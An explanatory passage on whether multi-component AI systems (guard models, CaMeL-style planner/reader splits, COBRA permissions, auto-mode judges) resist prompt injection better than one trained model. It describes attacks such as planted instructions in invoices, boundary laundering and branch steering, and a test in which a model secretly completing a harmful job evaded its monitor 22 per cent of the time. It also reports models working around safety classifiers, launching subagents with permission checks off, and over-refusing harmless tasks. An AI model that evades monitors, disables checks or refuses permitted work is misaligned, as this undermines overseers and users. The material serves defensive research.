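Another 11 flaws would have been in the browser kernel. Further splitting would have done little about most of them, because in eight cases the browser failed to check what it was passing to the operating system, and some part of a browser has to make those calls. The remaining five flaws, outside these 11, couldn't be classified.

The design protected the files on the user's computer much better than the user's web accounts. An attacker who took over the engine could still read the user's cookies and saved passwords for every website. Barth and colleagues accepted this because ordinary web pages load material from many sites, and stricter limits would have broken those pages.

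Both studies estimate, without a trial, how bugs that people found in one design would affect another, but attackers facing the new design would have looked for different bugs. Barth and colleagues also report a real case from before Chromium's release, when they discovered that a flaw in a library it used let a web page request material it had no right to. Although nobody had designed the browser kernel with this flaw in mind, it blocked the requests for local files. It passed on the requests for other websites.

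### The doer and the checker

Engineers of safety-critical machines such as cars and aircraft use a related arrangement, often called the *doer/checker* pattern. A complex component, the doer, works out what to do, and a much simpler one, the checker, enforces a few limits. Engineers concentrate their testing and proofs on the checker. In an automated car, a complicated planner might choose the path, while a small checker stops the car if the path would lead to a collision. The planner can then be too complicated to verify, as long as engineers can verify the checker.

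This works only if neither component can interfere with the other. The doer must not be able to change the checker's code or memory or use up its computing time, and a fault in the checker must not corrupt the doer's work. A microkernel can provide this isolation, but Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, notes that commercial microkernel systems have also had critical vulnerabilities. Heiser's remedy is to prove mathematically that the kernel's code matches its specification, which is practical only because the kernel is small.

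In the email assistant, the rule layer is simple enough to be a checker in this sense. The judge isn't, because nobody can verify a language model in the same way. The main model must also be unable to change the rule layer or the data it relies on. If the main model can add contacts and the rule layer treats every contact as an approved payee, the main model can approve its own payees, much as the touchscreen driver could replace the phone's starting software.

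### Planning a payment without reading the email

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. One plans and acts but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but can't act. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, added ordinary code to track where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design with an agent that reads a channel's messages, finds someone's address in them and writes to it. Applied to the plumber's invoice, it would work like this:

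1. The planner, a language model, receives the user's request and the list of tools, but no email. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, makes the payment and sends the reply.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and gives it to the reader, another language model.
3. The reader has no tools. It returns an amount, $240, and an account number.
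4. The interpreter stores these values with labels that record where they came from and who may see them. It also tracks which later values depend on them. The planner never sees any of the values.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, the payee, the amount and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

If the email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the reader may be misled, but it can only return a wrong amount or account number. The planner's program has no step that forwards the mailbox, and nothing in the email can add one. Security researchers call this property *control-flow integrity*.

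A forged email can still supply the wrong account number, which the labels and policies are meant to address. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a policy that forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. It would block the plumber's real invoice as well as the forged one, because both arrive by email. The designer would have to loosen it, perhaps by accepting emailed amounts under the cap but allowing payments only to accounts the user has saved or confirmed. This would prevent a forger from redirecting the money, though a dishonest plumber could still inflate the bill.

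### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Many tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions in the material the agent reads. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. In later measurements it also stopped the attacks but completed fewer tasks. In one comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported in *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 41.5 per cent to zero but halved the tasks completed, from 62 to 31 per cent. To save computing, the researchers had limited its planner to three attempts instead of ten, which accounts for about four percentage points of the loss.

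In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in October 2026. They adapted AgentDojo so that an orchestrator divides each task among specialised agents, and ran 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks on each model. The table compares ordinary agents, agents that each use CaMeL, and "multi-CaMeL", which also protects the messages between agents.

| Model | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, ordinary | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
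|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 54% | 53% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 25% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 42% | 27% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 28% | 13% | 7% | 2.1% | 0% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. The strongest models lost the fewest tasks when they switched from an ordinary agent to CaMeL, probably because they write better plans. The table overstates Fable 5's loss, since the model often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the test looked like an attack. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91 per cent as an ordinary agent and 84 per cent with either version of CaMeL.

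GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without any separation, so adding separation reduced its useful work by 14 to 21 points with no measurable benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune. The test uses a fixed set of attacks, and in a large public competition where attackers could adapt, some attacks succeeded against every leading model. For a model this strong, any benefit from separation would come from stopping attacks that the test doesn't include.

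Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If the plumber writes that the invoice is on a website, a program that only searches attachments will fail, whereas an ordinary agent would open the website. A program may also continue with the wrong data. In another test, some agents couldn't find records for the requested machine or dates and returned similar ones, which the rest of the program used without detecting the mismatch.

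#### Letting a few words through

Programming tasks are especially hard to plan in advance. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 232 software bugs, with an instruction planted in each bug report. An ordinary agent fixed 61 per cent of the bugs but followed 97 per cent of the planted instructions. When one agent read the report and another changed the code, with nothing passed from the first to the second, both figures fell to zero, as expected, since the second agent never learned what was broken.

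Hu and colleagues' own system lets the reader send the acting agent a hint of up to 100 characters at each step, and another model call screens the hint for planted instructions. The system fixed 62.5 per cent of the bugs and followed none of the planted instructions. Hu and colleagues reasoned that strong models usually follow planted instructions only in long, persuasive text, which doesn't fit into a short hint. In a tougher test, they wrote attacks for this system and made the reader pass them on. These succeeded in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7 per cent. None of the 11 worked again in five reruns each, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also let more attacks through.

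A length limit would protect the email assistant less well, because a false account number fits easily into 100 characters.

#### Added cost

Separation can add very little overhead in software. Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, estimates from typical switching times that a microkernel adds about 4 per cent to processor use on a busy system. Separating language models adds far more overhead. Hu and colleagues' system cost about twice as much to run as an ordinary agent.

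*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied two separated designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The version based on CaMeL, which plans once, used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The other, which calls its planner again at every step with the whole history, used 29.6 times as many as the unprotected agent. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the CaMeL version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five.

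### When one protected agent instructs another

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, the few attacks that got past CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In the email assistant, the orchestrator might ask a mail agent to summarise the plumber's invoice, then tell a messaging agent, "Send the user this summary", followed by the text. The orchestrator's own planner never sees the summary. But the messaging agent treats everything from the orchestrator as its user's instruction, so its planner reads the summary, including any command that someone planted in the invoice.

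Each agent follows CaMeL's rules correctly, but the system as a whole is not protected. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted text becomes trusted by crossing an interface. They prove that, under mild assumptions, it can happen in any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source. It succeeded in only about 0.2 per cent of their attacks, but they took the attack goals from a test built for single agents, so an attacker who targeted this weakness would probably succeed more often.

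Multi-CaMeL solves the problem by changing the interface so that each message between agents has two parts, an instruction and a set of sealed values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the summary must be sent as a sealed value, which the messaging agent can send but its planner can't read. However, the current code can miss some indirect dependencies, such as a value that depends on which branch of the program ran.

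Messages between Claude Code's main agent and its subagents have a similar problem, which Anthropic handles by having the judge compare each new task with the original conversation. Multi-CaMeL instead prevents the problem from arising, but it completes fewer tasks, as the table shows.

### False data in a permitted plan

A plan usually contains branches. The email assistant's program might pay an overdue invoice at once but ask the user about any other. An attacker who can make the invoice look overdue doesn't need to add a step to the program, because the harmful branch is already there. Foerster and colleagues named this *branch steering*. Agents that use a screen are especially vulnerable because their planners have to allow for many things the screen might show. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks.

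*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection a fixed plan gives on its own. Of 74 attacks, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 against Foerster and colleagues' CaMeL version, which had no policies on data. The researchers designed these attacks to exploit this gap. The same fixed-plan design stopped all 51 attacks in an existing set that tried to introduce new actions. So separating the planner from the reader removes the reader's power to choose new actions but hardly affects its power to misreport what is on the screen.

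Zingrillo and colleagues' system, COBRA, also gives each branch its own permissions. Before the reader sees anything, the planner lists the websites, operations and values that each branch may use. Ordinary code then checks every web request and tool call against the running branch's list. It doesn't check clicks, because a click could open a preview or confirm a bank transfer, and only the resulting request shows which.

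None of 199 attacks succeeded against the complete COBRA system. When the researchers switched off the protection that each group of attacks was meant to test, 174 of the 199 succeeded. This comparison is the most direct support for the sixth prediction, because the model, the task and the attack stayed the same and only the enforced limits changed. However, the researchers wrote both the attacks and the defense, which favours the defense. On four tests by other teams, COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks, although 1,210 of those came from a single test.

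COBRA still can't establish whether an invoice is really overdue. Its planner is meant to detect when a decision or value depends on something only an untrusted source can supply, and to ask the user before starting. It asked in 20 of 22 such cases. In a follow-up with 11 harmless tasks, COBRA completed 10 when a simulated user supplied the missing value. When the user instead told it to use the value already on record, it stopped each time without completing the task. Part of COBRA's safety comes from not using data it can't verify, so the user has to verify that data instead.

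Limiting what the agent can do also means it completes fewer tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51 per cent of 361 computer tasks as an ordinary agent and 39 per cent when it filled both roles in COBRA, with up to five attempts at each task.

### Chrome combines a watcher with limits on authority

In December 2025, Google announced protections for Chrome's browsing agent, including a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each action. Parker writes that CaMeL partly inspired the Critic. But Chrome's planner reads web pages, as an ordinary agent does, and Google describes it as inherently vulnerable to planted instructions. The Critic is a watcher: it can veto the planner's actions but doesn't reduce the planner's authority. An advantage of this design is that the agent can still change its plan in response to what it finds.

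Other parts of the design do limit the agent's authority. A separate function, which web content can't influence directly, decides which sites are relevant to the task, and the agent can't act on any others. Ordinary code stops the agent from opening web addresses it has made up, since an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. The agent also needs the user's permission to visit sites listed as sensitive, such as banks, or to sign in with a saved password, which the model can't access directly.

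If a planted instruction fooled both the planner and the Critic while the agent was shopping for a T-shirt, the damage should be limited to the sites for that task. This is stricter than the original Chromium design, in which a hijacked rendering engine could reach every website. Google had at first built only a simpler version, which tracked the sites where the agent could act but kept no separate list of read-only sites. The announcement gives no figures for attacks stopped or tasks lost, so we know from Chrome that a large product can use these ideas, but we don't know how well they work there.

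### What permissions can't decide

A permission covers a type of action, and some harmful actions are of a permitted type. In one of the outside tests of COBRA, two of 21 attacks depended only on the wording of a comment that the agent was allowed to post. In another, 13 harmful calls used the same tools and values as harmless ones, because the harm happened inside the service that received them. The email assistant is allowed to write to the plumber, so it can also send an insult or promise to pay double. Only a component that assesses the content, such as the judge, could stop such messages.

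Someone also has to write the permissions, and in COBRA the planner does. Of the 30 sets that Zingrillo and colleagues compared with handwritten ones, 28 gave the right decisions, one blocked a legitimate action, and one allowed a forbidden action. Without a list of the operations a website's requests perform, COBRA can only allow or block the whole site, and all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. It blocked all 14 when it had a list. Few sites publish such lists, and the researchers' tool for generating them automatically found every necessary operation for 18 of 25 web tasks.

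Some rules are hard to enforce by checking one tool call at a time. A company might require its assistant to send a receipt after every payment. CaMeL's policies run when the program calls a tool, so they aren't suited to detecting that a later call is missing. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program before it starts and, if any path breaks a rule, sends the program back to the planner for repair. The check has to simplify loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

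Above all, useful agents need broad access. A programming agent has to run code, which can do almost anything its environment allows. An assistant that answers email has to be able to write to people the user has never met, so each restriction on whom it may contact also blocks some legitimate replies. Users who find restrictions annoying may also loosen them, as some Codex users did.

Narrow permissions are less inconvenient for payments, because most people pay fairly few accounts and can confirm a new one. If someone breaks into the plumber's mailbox and sends a convincing invoice with a new account number, the user may confirm the change even if the planner, reader and interpreter all work correctly. The monthly cap would still limit the loss to $500, as long as none of the models can raise it.

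## Is a split system safer than one well-trained model?

In the AgentDojo test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted every planted instruction without a separate component to protect it. If training alone can do that, the email assistant may not need its filter and judge. The simplest test is to run the same attacks on the same model with and without guards. Most published tests of this kind come from Anthropic, which sells both the models and the guards.

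### Two coding agents under the same attacks

In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs attacked Claude Code and Codex on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic published the results in August, when it made auto mode the default. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Each contained a planted instruction for the agent to do something irreversible, such as leak private data or commit financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts.

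| Model | Attacks succeeding, no guards | Attacks succeeding, with guards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The scenarios and browser tools stayed the same throughout, so the difference across each row mainly reflects the guards. Codex's judge cut the successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 69 per cent, from 137 to 42. The difference between the rows is harder to interpret, because the two products use different agent software and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a higher reasoning setting. Even so, the choice of main model mattered more than the judge. Attacks succeeded about 200 times as often against unguarded GPT-5.6 Sol as against the unguarded Claude models, and more than 60 times as often even when GPT-5.6 Sol had its judge.

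We can learn almost nothing about auto mode from the Claude row. If each of the three models was tested on all 720 attempts, 0.09 per cent is two successful attacks in 2,160, so even a poor guard could have brought the figure to zero. For any one model, no successes in 720 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent.

Anthropic paid for the test and published it in an article promoting its own product. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. These attacks might transfer better to newer Claude models than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make Claude's result more impressive, but Anthropic may also have trained the newer models to resist the attacks that worked on the old one. Nobody tuned the attacks to the models or guards in the table. Later in August, according to Willison (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger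 reported an attack that gets past auto mode about 80 per cent of the time. Both products have changed since the test. OpenAI had released a new version of its judge by the time the article appeared, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5 in November.

Another test found a smaller gap between the base models. The security company Gray Swan built the test with British and American government institutes and several developers, using attacks from public competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model, gives the results. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2 per cent of the time against Opus 5 without additional safeguards, and 20 per cent of the time against the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

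### Better training against better guards

The same system card compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, with and without guards, which lets readers weigh a better model against a better guard. The browser test used all of auto mode, while the other two tests used only its input filter.

| Attack attempts succeeding | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with guards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with guards |
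|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 31.5% | 0.08% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Computer screen | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.54% | 0.25% |

Opus 4.8 with guards was much safer than Opus 5 alone in the browser test, but less safe in the other two. The results probably differ because auto mode adds a judge to the input filter, though the attacks differed as well. Opus 5 with guards did best in all three tests, so an operator who can have both Opus 5 and the guards has no reason to choose between them. Opus 5 also differs from Opus 4.8 in much more than its safety training, so its gain in safety can't all be due to that training.

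Results from 2025 also depended on the quality of the guard. Anthropic tested its browser agent with an attacker that combined many known techniques. Attacks succeeded 13.8 per cent of the time against Sonnet 4 alone and 10.7 per cent with the safeguards then in use. The newer Opus 4.5 did better alone, at 8 per cent, but improved safeguards cut Sonnet 4's rate to 2 per cent. Not every product's guards help this much. When Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) sent malicious requests to three coding agents in *IssueTrojanBench*, the agent software accounted for none of the rejections.

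### A guard that switched to a weaker model

A guard can also make a system easier to attack. When Claude Fable 5's classifier detects a request that might help with a cyberattack, it can pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it. Opus 4.8 is older and less capable, so it gives a would-be attacker less help, but it is also easier to hijack with planted instructions.

Anthropic's July tests left out this rerouting. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 included it for the first time, using the same kind of attacker on 40 coding scenarios. Neither column in the table includes the input filter.

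| Model | Attacks succeeding, July, no rerouting | Attacks succeeding, September, with rerouting | Responses that came from Opus 4.8 in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in July, Fable 5 in September | 0.45% | 9.70% | 99% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 2.68% | 57% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.3% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 works as a control because none of its requests went to another model. Its result hardly changed, which suggests that the test had not become harder. The other two models got worse, and the one with more rerouting got much worse. Adding the input filter lowered Fable 5's rate to 2.42 per cent, still more than five times its rate with no guards.

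This is the clearest case of a split system doing worse than the single model inside it. The classifier and Opus 4.8 both worked as designed, so it is also an interaction failure of the kind Tang and colleagues described. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact. But the effect depends on the task. In Gray Swan's test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded about as rarely with rerouting (one in 1,653) as without it (four in 5,471). The comparison also leaves out the benefit of rerouting, which protects against people who want help with cyberattacks.

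### What training doesn't fix

Opus 5 resisted planted instructions far better than Opus 4.8, but it was no better at refusing harmful programming requests. When Anthropic gave the models such requests without extra safeguards, Opus 4.8 refused 89.4 per cent and Opus 5 refused 89.0 per cent. Mythos 5.1, tested later on a slightly revised set, refused 90.3 per cent, so with training alone, all three models failed to refuse roughly one in ten.

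A new model can also be worse than an earlier one. In a test of harmful tasks on a computer, refusals rose from 81.7 per cent with Opus 4.8 to 93.8 per cent with Opus 5, then fell to 85.7 per cent with Mythos 5.1. An operator who relies entirely on training has to accept such changes, while one with a separate guard can keep the same guard when replacing the main model. The guard then needs retesting on the new model's mistakes.

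The safety of a split system still depends partly on how its main model behaves, because a guard works best when that model doesn't try to get around it. Anthropic found the Fable and Mythos 5.1 model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored internally. Very rarely, the model started subagents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

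To test a less cooperative model, Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to do an ordinary job on a real computer system and also secretly complete a harmful one. A monitor built on Opus 4.8 read everything the model wrote, including its reasoning. With extended reasoning switched off, Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful job in about half of its attempts, and did so undetected in 22 per cent of all attempts. The monitor therefore caught a little over half of the completed harmful jobs. That is a real benefit if the main model's training has failed, but it would not make the model safe to use.

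### Monitors compared with people

Anthropic reports figures for auto mode from a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did programming work in a test environment and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the research company running the study replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

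| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers' misses were only weakly correlated with auto mode's (ρ of about 0.09). But adding the testers to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, because the testers rejected so few. The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

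The study is good evidence that people are poor at checking a long series of routine requests, and it supports replacing that kind of review with a judge. But it doesn't compare a split system with a single model. The research company inserted the dangerous command itself, so a well-trained main model had no chance to avoid proposing it. The testers also weren't protecting their own work. Anthropic gives no false alarm rates for the study, and a judge that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

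People may review better when they have less to review. Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it said that switching to it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

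#### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4 per cent of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval.

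These figures are compatible with auto mode being safer, but they can't establish it, because both are shares of flagged sessions and we don't know how often each kind of session gets flagged. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, then about 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto mode sessions in every 10,000 would contain serious harm. Auto mode would be slightly worse despite its lower percentage. Users also chose which mode to use, and probably chose differently for risky work. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to share it.

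### Many bounded services or one general agent

The argument for dividing AI systems goes well beyond guard models. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. Together they could do anything a general agent could, including designing better AI. Drexler argued that people could therefore get the benefits of very capable AI without building a single agent that pursues broad, long-term goals of its own.

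Bounded services would also be easier to control. People could test each one on its own task and limit the information it receives. They could have services check one another, and make it hard for them to collude against users by training them differently and limiting communication between them. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) applies this idea to systems built from language models. Some models propose plans, others assess them, people choose one, and other components carry it out in limited steps.

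One objection is that integrated agents will perform better. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system which chooses its own actions can also choose what to look up and what to think about, so it will learn and work better than one that only answers questions. Companies would then be under pressure to build agents even if bounded tools were safer. The measurements described earlier support the claim about performance for some tasks. Agent teams did much worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft, and separating the planner from the reader made CaMeL complete fewer tasks. But teams did better than a single agent at financial analysis.

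The other objection is that harmless parts can combine into something harmful. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes hypothetical automated companies that each serve their owners and trade with one another, but together use up resources people need to survive. No single system needs to have this outcome as a goal. The same problem arises on a small scale in the email assistant, where a component that can only read email still has some control over payments if its output decides which account receives the money.

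Today's products combine the two approaches. The email assistant looks like one broad agent to its user, and its main model is general, but the components around it have narrow jobs and limited authority. The evidence from guard models supports adding such components. It is much less relevant to Drexler's larger claim that bounded services could replace general agents altogether.

### The developers' disagreement

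Developers of AI agents have debated the more practical question of whether one agent works better than several. In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued against using several. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes its view that collaborating agents produce "fragile systems" because decisions become too dispersed and the agents can't share enough context. In *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), the company's co-founder Walden Yan compares passing a task between agents to a game of telephone.

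The day after Cognition's article, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent directs several subagents. It outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal test. But Anthropic also reported that its multi-agent systems typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from using almost four times as many tokens. Anthropic's tasks also differed from Cognition's. Several agents can read separate sources independently, whereas pieces of code have to work together.

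The two companies' advice has since moved closer. Ten months later, Cognition wrote that "a narrower class" of multi-agent systems now works, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) reports that Cognition's separate reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, about 58 per cent of them severe. The reviewer starts without Devin's conversation because models make worse decisions when their context gets long. Anthropic had a similar reason for keeping its judge's transcript short. According to the blog gu-log, Anthropic's later guide recommends several agents only when unrelated material would clutter one agent's context, when work can run in parallel, or when parts of a task need specialists.

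Cognition's reviewer is useful evidence for separate checking, but the summary doesn't compare it with a single agent that uses the same amount of compute to review its own code. Cognition also had trouble with a small model that was supposed to call on a stronger one, because the small model often failed to detect when it needed help. A small guard model that decides what a larger one reviews could have the same weakness.

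The disagreement may change again if companies train models for teamwork. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that they would, and that teams coordinated only by clever prompts wouldn't last. Cognition also expects training to solve some of its communication problems. Tests of today's teams may underestimate later ones, just as tests of older models underestimate what training alone can now achieve.

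### What a fair test would need

A fair test would build two systems from the same base model. The first would be a single integrated model with the best safety training its developers could manage. The second would add guards, a rule layer and narrow permissions. Three things would have to be equal between the two systems.

If the guards use 20 per cent as much computing as the main model, a fair comparison would give the single model an extra 20 per cent too, for example to reason for longer before each action. It would also let developers train the single model on the examples that taught the guards what to block. Anthropic's tests with guards switched on and off don't give the single model these extra resources, so they measure what a guard adds but not whether the same resources would have achieved more in the main model.

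**Usefulness.** Either system can look safer if its designers make it stricter. Claude Code's judge, for example, missed fewer overstepping actions when it used only its first stage, but it also blocked about 20 times as many harmless ones. Testers should adjust both systems to complete the same share of harmless tasks, say 80 per cent, before comparing the harmful actions that get through. Anthropic's article gives no task completion rates for the Trajectory Labs test, so we can't make this adjustment afterwards.

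**Attackers.** Each system needs its own attacker, with the same budget and the same knowledge of the design it faces. Testing with a fixed set of attacks can make a system look much safer than it is. Gray Swan later trained a stronger attacker for the 40 coding scenarios, and the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 without the input filter rose from 2.68 to 90.93 per cent. With the filter, the stronger attacker succeeded 18.21 per cent of the time, about as often as against the unfiltered Sonnet 5 (19.47 per cent). Gray Swan trained this attacker on the same scenarios it used for the test, which gave the attacker an advantage that real attackers rarely have.

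The results should also include how often attacks succeed over repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a computer screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Within 200 attempts, an attacker succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

Comparing two very safe systems requires a large test. Testers would need about 47,000 attempts against each system to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a success rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Repeating a few scenarios many times isn't enough, because attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same result.

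Finally, the testers should run each system as users would receive it. For the split system, that includes rerouting, timeouts and periods when a guard is down. They should also test for ordinary mistakes, such as paying $420 instead of $240, because a system that resists attackers can still misread an invoice. Only the large AI companies can run the full test on their strongest models, since it requires retraining them. An outside team could run it on a model whose weights anyone can download, although the results might differ for a stronger model.
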